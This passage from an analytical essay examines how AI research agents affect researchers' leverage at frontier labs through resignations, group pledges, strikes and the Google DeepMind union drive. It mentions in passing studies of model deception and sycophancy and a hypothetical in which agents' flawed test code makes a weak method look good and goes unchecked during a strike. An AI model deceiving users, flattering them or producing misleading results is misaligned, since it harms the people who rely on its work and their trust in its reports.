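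A horizon of 27 hours is a little over three working days. This suggests a lab could leave an agent alone for roughly that long with a well-defined piece of a missing researcher's work, if it can tolerate failure half the time. Somebody then has to look at the result and decide what comes next, so longer horizons make short absences easier to cover but help much less with permanent departures. METR's tasks presumably also require little knowledge of how a particular lab works, because its human testers had to be able to do them.

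### Execution and judgment

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

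So agents can already do more than carry out other people's ideas. But each failure was measurable, so an agent could try many methods and keep whatever improved the score. On this evidence, agents look able to replace researchers whose contribution is finding better methods for problems that others have already defined and measured.

Models do much worse when nobody can quickly measure success. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

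These scores don't show that judgment has declined. With 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so even the original model may have done little better than guess. The gap between models and people is larger and less likely to be due to chance. The newer models are far better than their predecessors at coding and mathematics, so getting better at executing research does not seem to automatically improve this kind of judgment.

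METR's November tests had similar results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article plausibly attributes this to the limits of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This method works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

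How well models do research work therefore seems to depend on how quickly a lab can check it, rather than on whether it is execution or judgment. Cunningham and colleagues cite AI developers' own tests in which models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem. The models rarely solved complex debugging problems, though, and debugging is execution by most definitions. Earlier evidence showed that when feedback is fast, models can match people at designing and interpreting experiments, which most people would call judgment.

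Poor judgment also becomes more expensive as labs buy more compute. Suppose a lab loses the person who chooses between research proposals and lets a model choose instead. If the *TASTE* scores applied, the model would pick the better proposal 60 times in 100 and a person 77 times. If each wrong choice wasted $1 million of compute, the 17 extra mistakes would cost $17 million. With experiments ten times as large, they would cost $170 million, which would give the lab more reason to keep the person. But the experts' labels are only opinions, and nobody has run the 184 proposals to see which were better. The lab would also be comparing the model with the available replacements, who may choose less well than the person who left.

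## The threat to quit

A lab's loss when a researcher quits depends only partly on how often agents succeed at research tasks. The lab also has to find a successor, and a rival may gain from the departure. Agents reduce some of these losses much more than others.

### The parts of replacement cost

Hiring is the most visible cost of replacing a researcher who quits. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) cites surveys of ordinary employers that put the cost of hiring and training someone at about a month's pay. A top AI researcher costs far more to replace, because the lab has to outbid its rivals. AI agents may reduce the number of posts a lab needs to fill, but they don't make the few qualified people any cheaper to hire while other labs still want them.

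Recruits also need training. Steinhorn (2026) suggests in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that training new staff may be nearly impossible, because a new model can arrive before they have learned to work with the old one. That must be an exaggeration, since OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled their staff every year between 2022 and 2024. Agents should make training easier by answering newcomers' questions.

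A vacancy can also set a lab back in its race with other labs. At the success rates OpenAI reported for October, agents would make up for about 1.3 months of a six-month vacancy, which leaves 4.7. But METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they used to. If rivals have sped up as much, a project that stands still for 4.7 months falls as far behind as it once would have in nine. A vacancy can therefore put a lab further behind than it used to, even though agents shorten the delay.

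When a researcher who worked through agents quits, less unwritten knowledge is lost, because the researcher's instructions and the agents' results stay on record. These records are less useful for replacing the researcher's relationships. Korbak and colleagues write that close communication with outside investigators was essential to building trust during the Hugging Face investigation, when OpenAI was still developing its internal policies. A successor who read every message Korbak sent to METR would still have to earn that trust.

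A researcher who quits may also take some of what they know to a rival. Coxon worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, and Korbak at Anthropic before OpenAI. Contracts forbid people to take documents or code, but they still remember which approaches failed. Agents probably make this loss worse for now, because a rival that hears of a promising idea can have agents test it within days, when it once had to assign a team. The loss would be smaller if the rival's agents were about to find the same idea anyway.

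Finally, colleagues may follow someone who quits. If each departure leads to an average of r further departures, the lab eventually loses an average of 1 ÷ (1 − r) people per resignation, including the first. That is 1.25 people if r is 0.2 and two if r is 0.5. Anthropic began this way in 2021, when its founders quit OpenAI, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The lab keeps its agents when people leave, which protects it. But agents also allow a small breakaway group to do more research, provided it can pay for the chips.

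### If rivals have agents too

Researchers can only use the threat to quit if they have somewhere to go. Suppose a researcher is worth $5 million a year to their employer and has a $4 million offer from a rival. If only the employer's AI agents improve, and the researcher's value there falls to $3 million, the researcher can still leave for $4 million. If the rival's agents improve just as much, its offer may fall to $2.4 million, and the researcher loses most of the protection the offer gave.

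The second case is more likely, because the leading labs have agents of similar ability. But if agents and researchers are complements, better agents make researchers more valuable to every lab and so raise the offers they get. A rival may also bid for a researcher's knowledge of a competitor's methods, which its own agents can't supply.

The law affects how soon a researcher can take an offer. California voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so someone who leaves OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco can usually start at a rival almost immediately. English courts enforce such agreements if they are reasonable. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that some of Google DeepMind's UK staff had contracts that barred them from working for competitors for up to a year, while Google kept paying them.

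A restriction like this still leaves the lab with the delay, since the researcher has stopped working. But the rival gains less, because knowledge of a lab's methods goes out of date quickly. The restriction also weakens the researcher's outside option. At METR's latest pace, the length of tasks agents can complete would grow about tenfold in that year, and few rivals will promise a large sum today for someone who can't start until the year ends.

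Researchers keep working during an ordinary notice period, which helps the lab more directly. In three months, a departing researcher can write down much of what colleagues and agents will need. A lab can't rely on this if the researcher is leaving in protest.

### What sudden deaths reveal

To estimate how much losing an employee harms a firm, economists have studied sudden deaths, which usually have nothing to do with how the firm is doing. Resignations are a poor guide because people often leave when a firm is already in trouble.

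Jäger and colleagues searched German social security records for small firms where a full-time worker under 65 died between 1980 and 2007. They left out workers who had been hospitalized or had a long illness in the five years before. They then compared about 34,000 of these firms with similar firms where nobody had died. The firms had 14 employees on average, and the typical worker who died was a 46-year-old man earning about €32,000 a year.

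After a worker died, the surviving coworkers' earnings rose by about 0.6 percent in the following year, and they became more likely to stay. Their pay would not have changed if firms could easily hire replacements. Over five years, a firm's coworkers gained about €4,241 in total, or 13 percent of the dead worker's annual earnings. The gains went mainly to people in the same occupation. When a manager or a highly skilled worker died, coworkers in other occupations earned less, as one would expect if their productivity had depended on that person.

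Jäger and colleagues estimate that, to produce these effects, replacing a worker must cost between 65 and 278 percent of that worker's annual salary, far more than the month's pay in the surveys. The cost was higher where few people outside the firm did the same kind of work. Each additional hire also cost more than the last, so losing ten people at once would cost more than ten times as much as losing one.

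An average Anthropic employee costs about $1.3 million a year. The same percentages would put the replacement cost at roughly $0.8 million to $3.6 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.02 percent of the company's revenue in one quarter. On this estimate, losing one average employee would hardly affect a lab.

The comparison is very rough, because most of the German workers had trained as apprentices and none was racing other firms to build an AI model. The estimate also leaves out two of the losses that labs may fear most, because workers who die can't take secrets to a rival or recruit their colleagues to join them there. And it doesn't independently confirm the patent study's figure, because Jäger and colleagues extended the model that Kline and colleagues had used.

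Star scientists are a closer match to top AI researchers. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. It compared their coauthors on medical school faculties, in 5,267 star-coauthor pairs, with similar coauthors of stars who had not died. After a star died, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

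The average star had 47 such coauthors. If all of them lost 5 to 8 percent of their output, the combined loss equaled the work of two to four scientists, on top of the star's own output. A lab that looks only at a star's own projects may underestimate what it would lose.

The drop was larger for coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's. Coauthors of stars with good connections to the main US funding agency did no worse than other coauthors. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas more than a source of money or contacts. Agents that carry out experiments would not make up for the lost ideas, though agents that propose good experiments eventually might.

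Most of these coauthors ran their own laboratories, so the study doesn't measure what an employer loses. An AI lab can also move a departing researcher's colleagues onto another project, which a university can't do when a scientist dies. And a researcher who moves to another lab might still share some ideas publicly, while a scientist who dies can't share any new ones.

### OpenAI in November 2023

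The deaths in both studies came one at a time, but researchers can also threaten to leave as a group. The largest such threat at a frontier lab began on Friday, November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day. By Monday morning, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had announced that it would hire both men to lead a new AI research group.

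More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had taken part in the decision to dismiss Altman.

A threat by nearly everyone to leave would normally be hard to believe, because few employers could take on 700 people at once. Microsoft made this one credible. According to the letter, the company had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them, and a Microsoft executive said publicly that it would match their pay. Microsoft also had the chips and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there, leaving the board in charge of a company with few employees.

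Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and two new ones joined. The staff's threat to quit was probably a major reason for this, though investors were pressing for the same result. The employees also had money at stake, because Altman's removal had put in doubt a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

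The 2023 threat to quit OpenAI is a weak precedent for a threat over safety or military work. The staff wanted their chief executive back, and so did the company's main investor. If staff threatened to leave unless the company slowed down, they would be opposing both the chief executive and the investor, and probably no other company would offer them all jobs doing slower research. OpenAI also had no AI agents then that could continue its research without the staff. A board in the same position now would keep the models, the chips and the agents, and might hold out longer than the five days it did in 2023.

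### Pay since 2025

Most threats to quit are about pay and never become public. The highest known offers came in 2025, when Meta was trying to catch up with the frontier labs. The New York Times reported that a 24-year-old researcher declined about $125 million over four years, and that Meta then roughly doubled the offer.

Mark Zuckerberg said that summer that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power had good reason to compete hard for a few dozen top researchers. He was treating compute and researchers as complements.

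Such offers are weak evidence of everyone else's bargaining power. Staff at Google DeepMind told Steinhorn that their skills were scarce too, and that managers were so worried about people leaving that the company had not had layoffs in years. These staff supported the union and had a reason to stress their own importance. DeepMind was also growing, and a growing company has little need for layoffs even if it isn't afraid of resignations.

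Unvested shares make a threat to quit less credible, but money already received has the opposite effect. Someone who has enough money never to work again can quit over a principle with little personal sacrifice. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing stock market listings that should make it easier for staff to sell shares.

### OpenAI's policy changes in 2026

It is harder to tell whether the same leverage changed company policy. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and then, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. One person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

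Brockman's decision to cancel a $25 million donation to a political group is the clearest case of staff influence. But canceling it cost OpenAI nothing and saved Brockman money, so a small chance of losing a few valued people would have been enough to justify it. He may also have wanted to avoid an embarrassing argument with colleagues, in which case it hardly mattered how much replacing them would cost.

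The state bills probably had more than one cause. OpenAI attributes its positions to advances in its technology. Curi adds that AI companies had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape the rules in their favor. A last-minute endorsement fits this explanation well, because by then opposition may have had little chance of stopping the bill. Staff pressure could still have decided the timing.

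The best evidence of leverage would be a company making a change after its researchers threatened to leave, when competitors that faced no such threat did not make the same change. None of the accounts of the donation or the bills describes an explicit threat to quit. The staff may not have needed to make one, since executives know that their researchers get offers from rivals.

### The three firings at OpenAI

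On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni for mishandling sensitive information. All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

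The two sides disagree about the reasons for the firings. OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose specific reasons or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He described that communication as his job.

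Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the three researchers, she had permission to use the email account for recruiting and later asked for her access to be removed, but the IT department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says that senior people at OpenAI supported this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

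Without OpenAI's evidence, nobody outside the company can tell whether it punished dissent or enforced a rule. Either way, losing three people harms OpenAI far less than losing everyone who shares their concerns would. According to their letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The company defended the firings, but it would have had a strong reason to back down, as the board did in 2023, if it had expected many signatories to resign in protest.

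Korbak and colleagues worry that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. If they are right, the firings may have reduced staff leverage by more than the loss of three people would, since employees who won't tell one another what they think can hardly organize a credible threat to quit. Their letter ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people," a slogan that hundreds of employees had posted during the 2023 crisis.

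### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing toward AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives." Fortune reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not accuse them of faking it. His reason was that researchers who see the dangers keep going because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

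Coxon left the industry, so no rival gained from what he knew. His resignation therefore hurt Anthropic less than a move to OpenAI would have. Leaving the industry also made him more persuasive to the public, who could see that he hadn't quit for a better job.

The blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to continue building. A lab that believes its rivals won't stop stands to lose much more by slowing down alone than from one researcher's departure.

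Coxon's influence was mainly political. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. This kind of influence depends on having seen the work from inside and on being believed, so agents could take over all of Coxon's research without weakening his influence.

### Liguori's resignation from Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She objected to Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with Israel, and later to Google's deal with the Pentagon. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she first tried to change the company from inside. She wrote to her team asking to discuss Nimbus at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She also signed the unsuccessful April 2026 petition against the Pentagon deal.

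*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on October 20. By then Google had managed without her work for nearly six months, so it could be fairly sure that it could continue to do so.

*'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Alex Turner also quit DeepMind, after months of urging tighter limits on the Pentagon deal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites BBC reporting that others had left or were preparing to. The resignations did not end the contract. The Pentagon had named eight companies in its agreements for classified networks, so Google could expect competitors to do the work if it withdrew.

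Google has defended its military business by saying that its work for Israel is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads, and by pointing to the oversight it applies to its public-sector work. These statements are about whether the contracts are acceptable, and they give no sign that resignations affected the decision.

Liguori did win a concession on DeepMind's contracts, which banned staff for life from disparaging the company. She broke this rule publicly, and in early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce it against people who criticized the company after leaving. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) adds that Google would ease the terms for new hires.

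Her publicity probably helped cause this change, but the cost of replacing her probably did not. Current staff were also challenging the clause, and a union vote was approaching. The clause was also worth less to Google than it seemed, since UK law already voids agreements that stop workers from reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. As the concession rule predicts, Google gave up the clause but kept a contract that was worth much more to it.

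### What happens to those who stay

Liguori had thought that fighting from inside was valuable, and she supported the union before she left. A common objection to quitting in protest is that it uses up the leverage and leaves the lab with a more compliant staff. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers strongly oppose a military contract and 20 of them quit. The lab replaces them with people who knew about the contract when they applied. The next threat comes from 10 people instead of 30, and the lab has less reason to take it seriously.

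Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led an OpenAI team working on how to control AI far more capable than people, both resigned in May 2024. Leike publicly criticized the company's priorities and joined Anthropic. OpenAI then dissolved the team, so the resignations removed two of the company's most senior advocates for that work without preserving it.

Yet some people who stay still dissent. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that bad publicity after Liguori's departure may have made managers more cautious toward the union. The German evidence also suggests that a departure makes colleagues in similar jobs harder to do without, though their pay rose by less than 1 percent on average.

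The objection is therefore strongest when people leave quietly and one at a time. A resignation that draws attention can help those who remain, but each person can do this only once, and the public may lose interest after many resignations.

### A pledge to resign together

Some people who want researchers to have more influence propose a public pledge instead. Staff would promise to resign together if the lab crossed a stated line, and the promise would take effect only if enough colleagues had signed. Signatories would keep their jobs and their leverage as long as the lab did not cross the line.

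Promising to quit only if enough colleagues do too protects individuals, since nobody has to leave alone. It can also make the threat more powerful. Suppose that losing n researchers costs a lab $100,000 × n², so each departure costs more than the one before. Losing one researcher costs $100,000, and losing 100 costs $1 billion. The staff want a concession that would cost the lab $500 million.

If each of 100 researchers independently has a 60 percent chance of leaving, about 60 will go, and the lab expects to lose about $360 million, so it refuses their demands. If instead there is a 60 percent chance that all 100 leave together, the expected loss is $600 million, and the lab concedes. The average number of departures is the same in both cases, but losing all 100 researchers does disproportionately more damage than losing 60. If every departure did the same damage, threatening to leave together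 would give the researchers no advantage.

A third party could hold the signatures on a pledge to quit and tell the lab only how many there are. This would make it harder for managers to fire the organizers before the pledge had enough support. The third party could also keep the number secret until it was large enough to matter, because a low count would show the lab that the threat was weak.

The line is hard to draw. The two sides will argue about whether the lab has crossed a vague line, and the lab can find a way around a precise one. If only a disaster would cross the line, staff will quit too late to prevent it, but they won't give up millions of dollars over a minor breach. Staff who object to military contracts may also care about a different line from those who fear extinction.

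Signatories would still have to want to leave when the time came. The OpenAI staff who threatened to quit in 2023 could have gone to Microsoft, but if every frontier lab has crossed the line, moving to a rival makes no sense and signatories have to leave the industry, as Coxon did. Researchers on work visas might also have to leave the country. Nonprofits could employ some of them, since many nonprofits are exempt from the annual US cap on skilled-worker visas, but they would have to find real work and a great deal of money for hundreds of people at once.

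So a pledge to quit avoids the objection to quitting only while it works as a threat. If the lab crosses the line anyway, it either loses its most determined critics all at once or, if the signatories break their word, learns that it can ignore the next pledge.

The lab can also choose when to cross the line. Suppose it expects AI agents to cut the cost of losing those 100 people from $1 billion to $200 million within a year. The expected loss from the same pledge would fall from $600 million to $120 million, well below the $500 million cost of the concession. A lab in no hurry could therefore wait a year before crossing the line.

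## The threat to strike

Researchers who strike give up much less than researchers who quit. They keep their jobs and normally keep their unvested shares, so a lab will believe a threat to strike more readily than a threat to resign. But the lab also expects the strikers to return, which makes the threat less frightening. The damage from a strike depends on how much of the lab's business continues without them.

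### What stops and what continues

A strike by researchers wouldn't cut off a frontier lab's income as quickly as a walkout cuts off a car factory's, because the lab's customers pay to use models that it has already trained.

Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind over its military contracts, told Steinhorn that labs could not withstand a strike, because systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance. That is true of a strike by the engineers who keep the models online, since a lab could lose customers within days. Researchers mostly work on the next model, so a strike by them alone might take months to reduce sales. The table shows roughly what would happen to each kind of work.

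| Work | Strike without agents | Strike with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Serving released models to customers | Continues | Continues |
| Fixing the code that serves them | Stops if engineers strike too | Mostly stops, because agents often fail at it |
| Watching training runs already under way | Stops | Mostly continues |
| Running experiments already planned | Stops | Continues until the plans run out |
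| Choosing new research directions | Stops unless managers step in | Stops unless managers step in |

The second and third rows follow OpenAI's October figures, in which agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code that serves models. The fourth row depends on how far ahead the lab has planned. General Motors used to build up inventories before a strike. A lab could similarly ask its researchers for detailed plans for the next few months of experiments, though researchers who expect a dispute have a reason to keep those plans short.

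A strike can stop a task only if the task needs a person, the person who does it is on strike, and nobody else can cover. Suppose the strikers normally do 60 percent of a lab's research, and managers and other offices can cover a third of whatever work is left undone. Without AI agents, the strike stops 40 percent of the research. If agents can do half of the strikers' work unsupervised, it stops 20 percent.

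### How long a lab could hold out

A lab in a strike also saves the strikers' pay. Suppose it earns 100 a week and pays its researchers 5. While they are out, its models fall behind its rivals' and customers gradually leave, so that it loses d of its weekly revenue in the first week, 2d in the second and so on. Its net loss is then:

net loss after n weeks = d × n(n + 1) ÷ 2 − 5n

If d is 2, the lab breaks even at four weeks, when the pay it has saved equals the revenue it has lost. After 26 weeks its net loss is 572, nearly six weeks' revenue. If agents keep enough research going to cut d to 1, the lab breaks even at nine weeks, and its net loss after 26 is only 221. A short strike therefore costs this lab nothing, and agents more than double how long a strike can last before the lab loses money.

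The formula counts only sales. A lab that believes it is in a race may care much more about a month's delay than about a month's lost revenue. A strike hurts such a lab from the first day. Agents still help the lab, because they shorten the delay.

Either way, agents raise the lab's disagreement payoff, which is what it gets without a deal. That is why the staff in the earlier bargaining example settled for 25 instead of 55 once agents could maintain 60 of the output.

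### Evidence from human replacements

Economists have no strike at a frontier lab to study, but they have studied when other employers replace strikers. In *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations*, Cramton and Tracy (1998) analyzed more than 300 large US strikes since 1980 and found that employers were less likely to hire replacements when the labor market was tight and when the strikers were experienced. Both conditions apply to top AI researchers, so on this evidence a lab would be unlikely to replace them with other people.

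Cramton and Tracy then used the predicted risk of replacement to explain whether unions chose a strike or a "holdout", in which staff keep working under the expired contract while talks continue. Unions called fewer strikes where replacement was more likely. Cramton and Tracy estimate that a ban on replacements would have increased the share of negotiations that led to a strike between 1982 and 1989 by 3 percentage points, or about 30 percent.

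If agents have the same effect, they will weaken strikes mainly by deterring them. A lab with capable agents might never have a strike, and the lack of one would be weak evidence that its staff were content.

*The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* (Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy, 1999) examines large private-sector contract negotiations in Canada from 1967 to early 1993, a period in which Quebec banned replacement workers and most other provinces did not. Wages were significantly higher under a ban. Bargaining theory predicts this, because a ban leaves the employer worse off if the two sides fail to agree.

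Strikes were also longer and more frequent under a ban, which is harder to explain, because both sides lose from a strike. Cramton and colleagues consider the result consistent with the usual explanation for strikes, that one side lacks information about the other. If the employer can't bring in replacements, a union has more to gain by striking to find out what the employer can afford. But almost all the negotiations under a ban took place in Quebec, so it is difficult to separate the law's effect from the effects of other things distinctive about the province.

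Agents should have the opposite effect to a ban, reducing both what staff win and how often they strike. Uncertainty about what agents can do alone could still cause strikes in the meantime.

### Hidden damage

Replacing strikers can cause losses that nobody notices at the time. In *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations* (2004), Krueger and Mas studied a labor dispute at Bridgestone/Firestone's tire plant in Decatur, Illinois. Workers there went on strike in July 1994, and the company hired permanent replacements. Tires made in Decatur during the dispute failed significantly more often than tires made there before or after it, and more often than tires from the company's other plants. Firestone recalled millions of tires in August 2000, after a series of fatal crashes.

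Bad relations between the workers and the company, and perhaps among the workers, seem to have mattered at least as much as the replacements' inexperience. In the monthly figures, defects were especially common in early 1994, when the company demanded wage concessions and the regular workforce was still making the tires. They were common again in late 1995 and early 1996, when replacements and returning strikers worked side by side.

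Unlike agents, researchers who return from a strike may have a grievance against the lab. They would have to build on work that agents did during the strike, and they might not mention the problems they see in it.

Agents could also cause hidden losses by accident. Suppose an agent makes an error in test code that makes a poor training method look good. A researcher might find the result suspicious and look for the error, but during a strike other agents may build on the result for weeks. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human replacements would make different ones. The lab does have records of what its agents did and can rerun the experiments after the strike, which is easier than tracking down defective tires already on the road. Nobody has measured how large these losses would be at a lab.

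Hidden losses improve the strikers' terms only if managers expect them. In the earlier example, suppose agents seem to keep 60 of the output going, but their errors will eventually cost the lab 20. If managers know this, they put the lab's disagreement payoff at 40, so agreement adds 50 and the staff get 10 + 25 = 35. Otherwise, the staff get 25 and the lab discovers the damage later. Researchers may know more than managers about how agents fail, but they have a reason to exaggerate, so their warnings may not change the terms much.

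Losses that fall on other people would not push the lab to settle, even if it foresaw them. Drivers suffered from the Decatur tires long before the recall hurt Firestone. If a lab released a badly tested model during a strike, the public might similarly bear most of the harm.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The most advanced attempt to organize staff at a frontier lab is at Google DeepMind in London. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, says the effort began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped its pledge against harmful uses of AI, such as weapons.

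The two unions involved are the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, decides whether a British employer has to recognize a union, which means negotiating with it as the representative of staff. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns an earlier application by the same two unions about Google UK, separate from their 2026 application for DeepMind.

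In early May 2026, about a week after Google signed its classified deal with the Pentagon, news broke that 98 percent of CWU members who voted at DeepMind had backed a bid for recognition. Only union members took part, although Lovely and several news outlets described this as DeepMind's UK staff voting to unionize. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, notes that there was no general vote of employees. Such strong support is unsurprising among people who had chosen to join the union, and the result doesn't show how many of their colleagues agreed.

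According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the staff wanted Google to:

- end the use of its AI by Israel and the US military
- restore its commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools
- create an independent ethics oversight body
- give each employee the right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds

The unions' letter gave management 10 working days to recognize them or take another step, such as agreeing to mediated talks. Google refused to recognize them but offered to meet through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. This opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend, and delayed any legal process that might force recognition (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*).

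The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had passed the matter to its human resources and labor relations staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to staff who opposed a union as well as those who wanted one.

On November 12, 2026, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot, whose result the company would have to respect. On December 1, Steinhorn wrote as if a vote was certain to take place soon, but Bot Mutiny's account suggests that the committee still had to rule on the application, and the staff leading the drive had said only that they expected a ballot in the coming months.

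### Who the union would represent

Nolan says the union would represent around 1,000 people, CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) says over 1,000, and Steinhorn says 1,200. These figures may describe different groups, since Bot Mutiny says the application covers roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn appears to count the whole London office. Unite the Union's undated *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* invites everyone Google employs in the UK to sign, about 7,000 people by Muvija M's count.

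How the group is defined matters for a strike as well as for the vote. A group made up of product staff could hold back improvements to Gemini but might have little effect on longer-term research. DeepMind also has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe, to which Google could transfer some of the work.

Employers and unions often disagree about which workers the union should represent. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the union should represent managers on the UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The two sides could not agree, so an arbitration committee scheduled a hearing for October 29 and expected to decide by November 20.

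The whole process can take much longer than that. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple store in Cambridge in May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared in June 2026 that the union was not entitled to it. Agents would improve so much in that time that a lab's researchers could be much easier to replace when their union won recognition than when it applied.

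Winning a ballot is also easier than stopping research. According to Steinhorn, the union will win if more people vote for it than against, and its supporters hope that more than half of the 1,200 staff will vote. If 601 people voted, 301 could secure recognition for everyone. If only those 301 went on strike, about three-quarters of the staff would still be at work.

Union membership may grow before any ballot. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices because a new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces. More recruiting could increase the number of people willing to strike, though a third union might also divide them.

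The staff have given different accounts of their power. Current and former Google employees told Nolan's magazine, Fortune, that workers had lost power since the Project Maven protests of 2018 because of layoffs across the industry, cost-cutting and spending on AI. Those who spoke to Steinhorn stressed how scarce their skills were. Both accounts could be right, since Google employs many people who are much easier to replace than DeepMind's researchers.

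### Research strikes

In May, DeepMind staff also raised the possibility of "research strikes", in which they would stay at work but avoid anything likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. According to the Guardian report that Lovely quotes, they would escape detection by continuing to make less important updates. Nolan describes research strikes as part of the unions' campaign, while Computer Weekly says staff were only considering them. Neither reports that one had taken place.

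A research strike resembles the holdouts in Cramton and Tracy's study. Its clear advantage over a full strike is that the strikers still get paid. Suppose that agents can produce 60 by themselves, and that the staff normally raise output to 100 and earn 25. During a research strike the staff add only 12, so output is 72 and the lab keeps 47 after paying them. An agreement would add 28, and the staff can expect half of that on top of their pay, or 25 + 14 = 39. A full strike would get them only 25.

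The advantage disappears if the lab stops paying, because the staff are then in the same position as if they had walked out. English courts allow an employer to withhold all pay from people who refuse part of their work, provided it has made clear that it won't accept partial work. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Board has long held that the law does not protect slowdowns, so an employer may dismiss people for taking part.

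Secrecy protects the strikers' pay, but a lab that doesn't know about the research strike has no reason to concede anything to end it. The organizers could announce the strike without naming anyone, but in the UK a union that organizes industrial action without a ballot and notice to the employer can be sued. The lab might also doubt the announcement, because research often goes slowly for other reasons.

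Agents make a research strike harder to hide. If agents can attempt the same improvements as the strikers, managers can compare the strikers' progress with the agents'. Managers can also give the important work to agents and leave the strikers with the minor updates they had chosen to do.

### What British law lets staff bargain over

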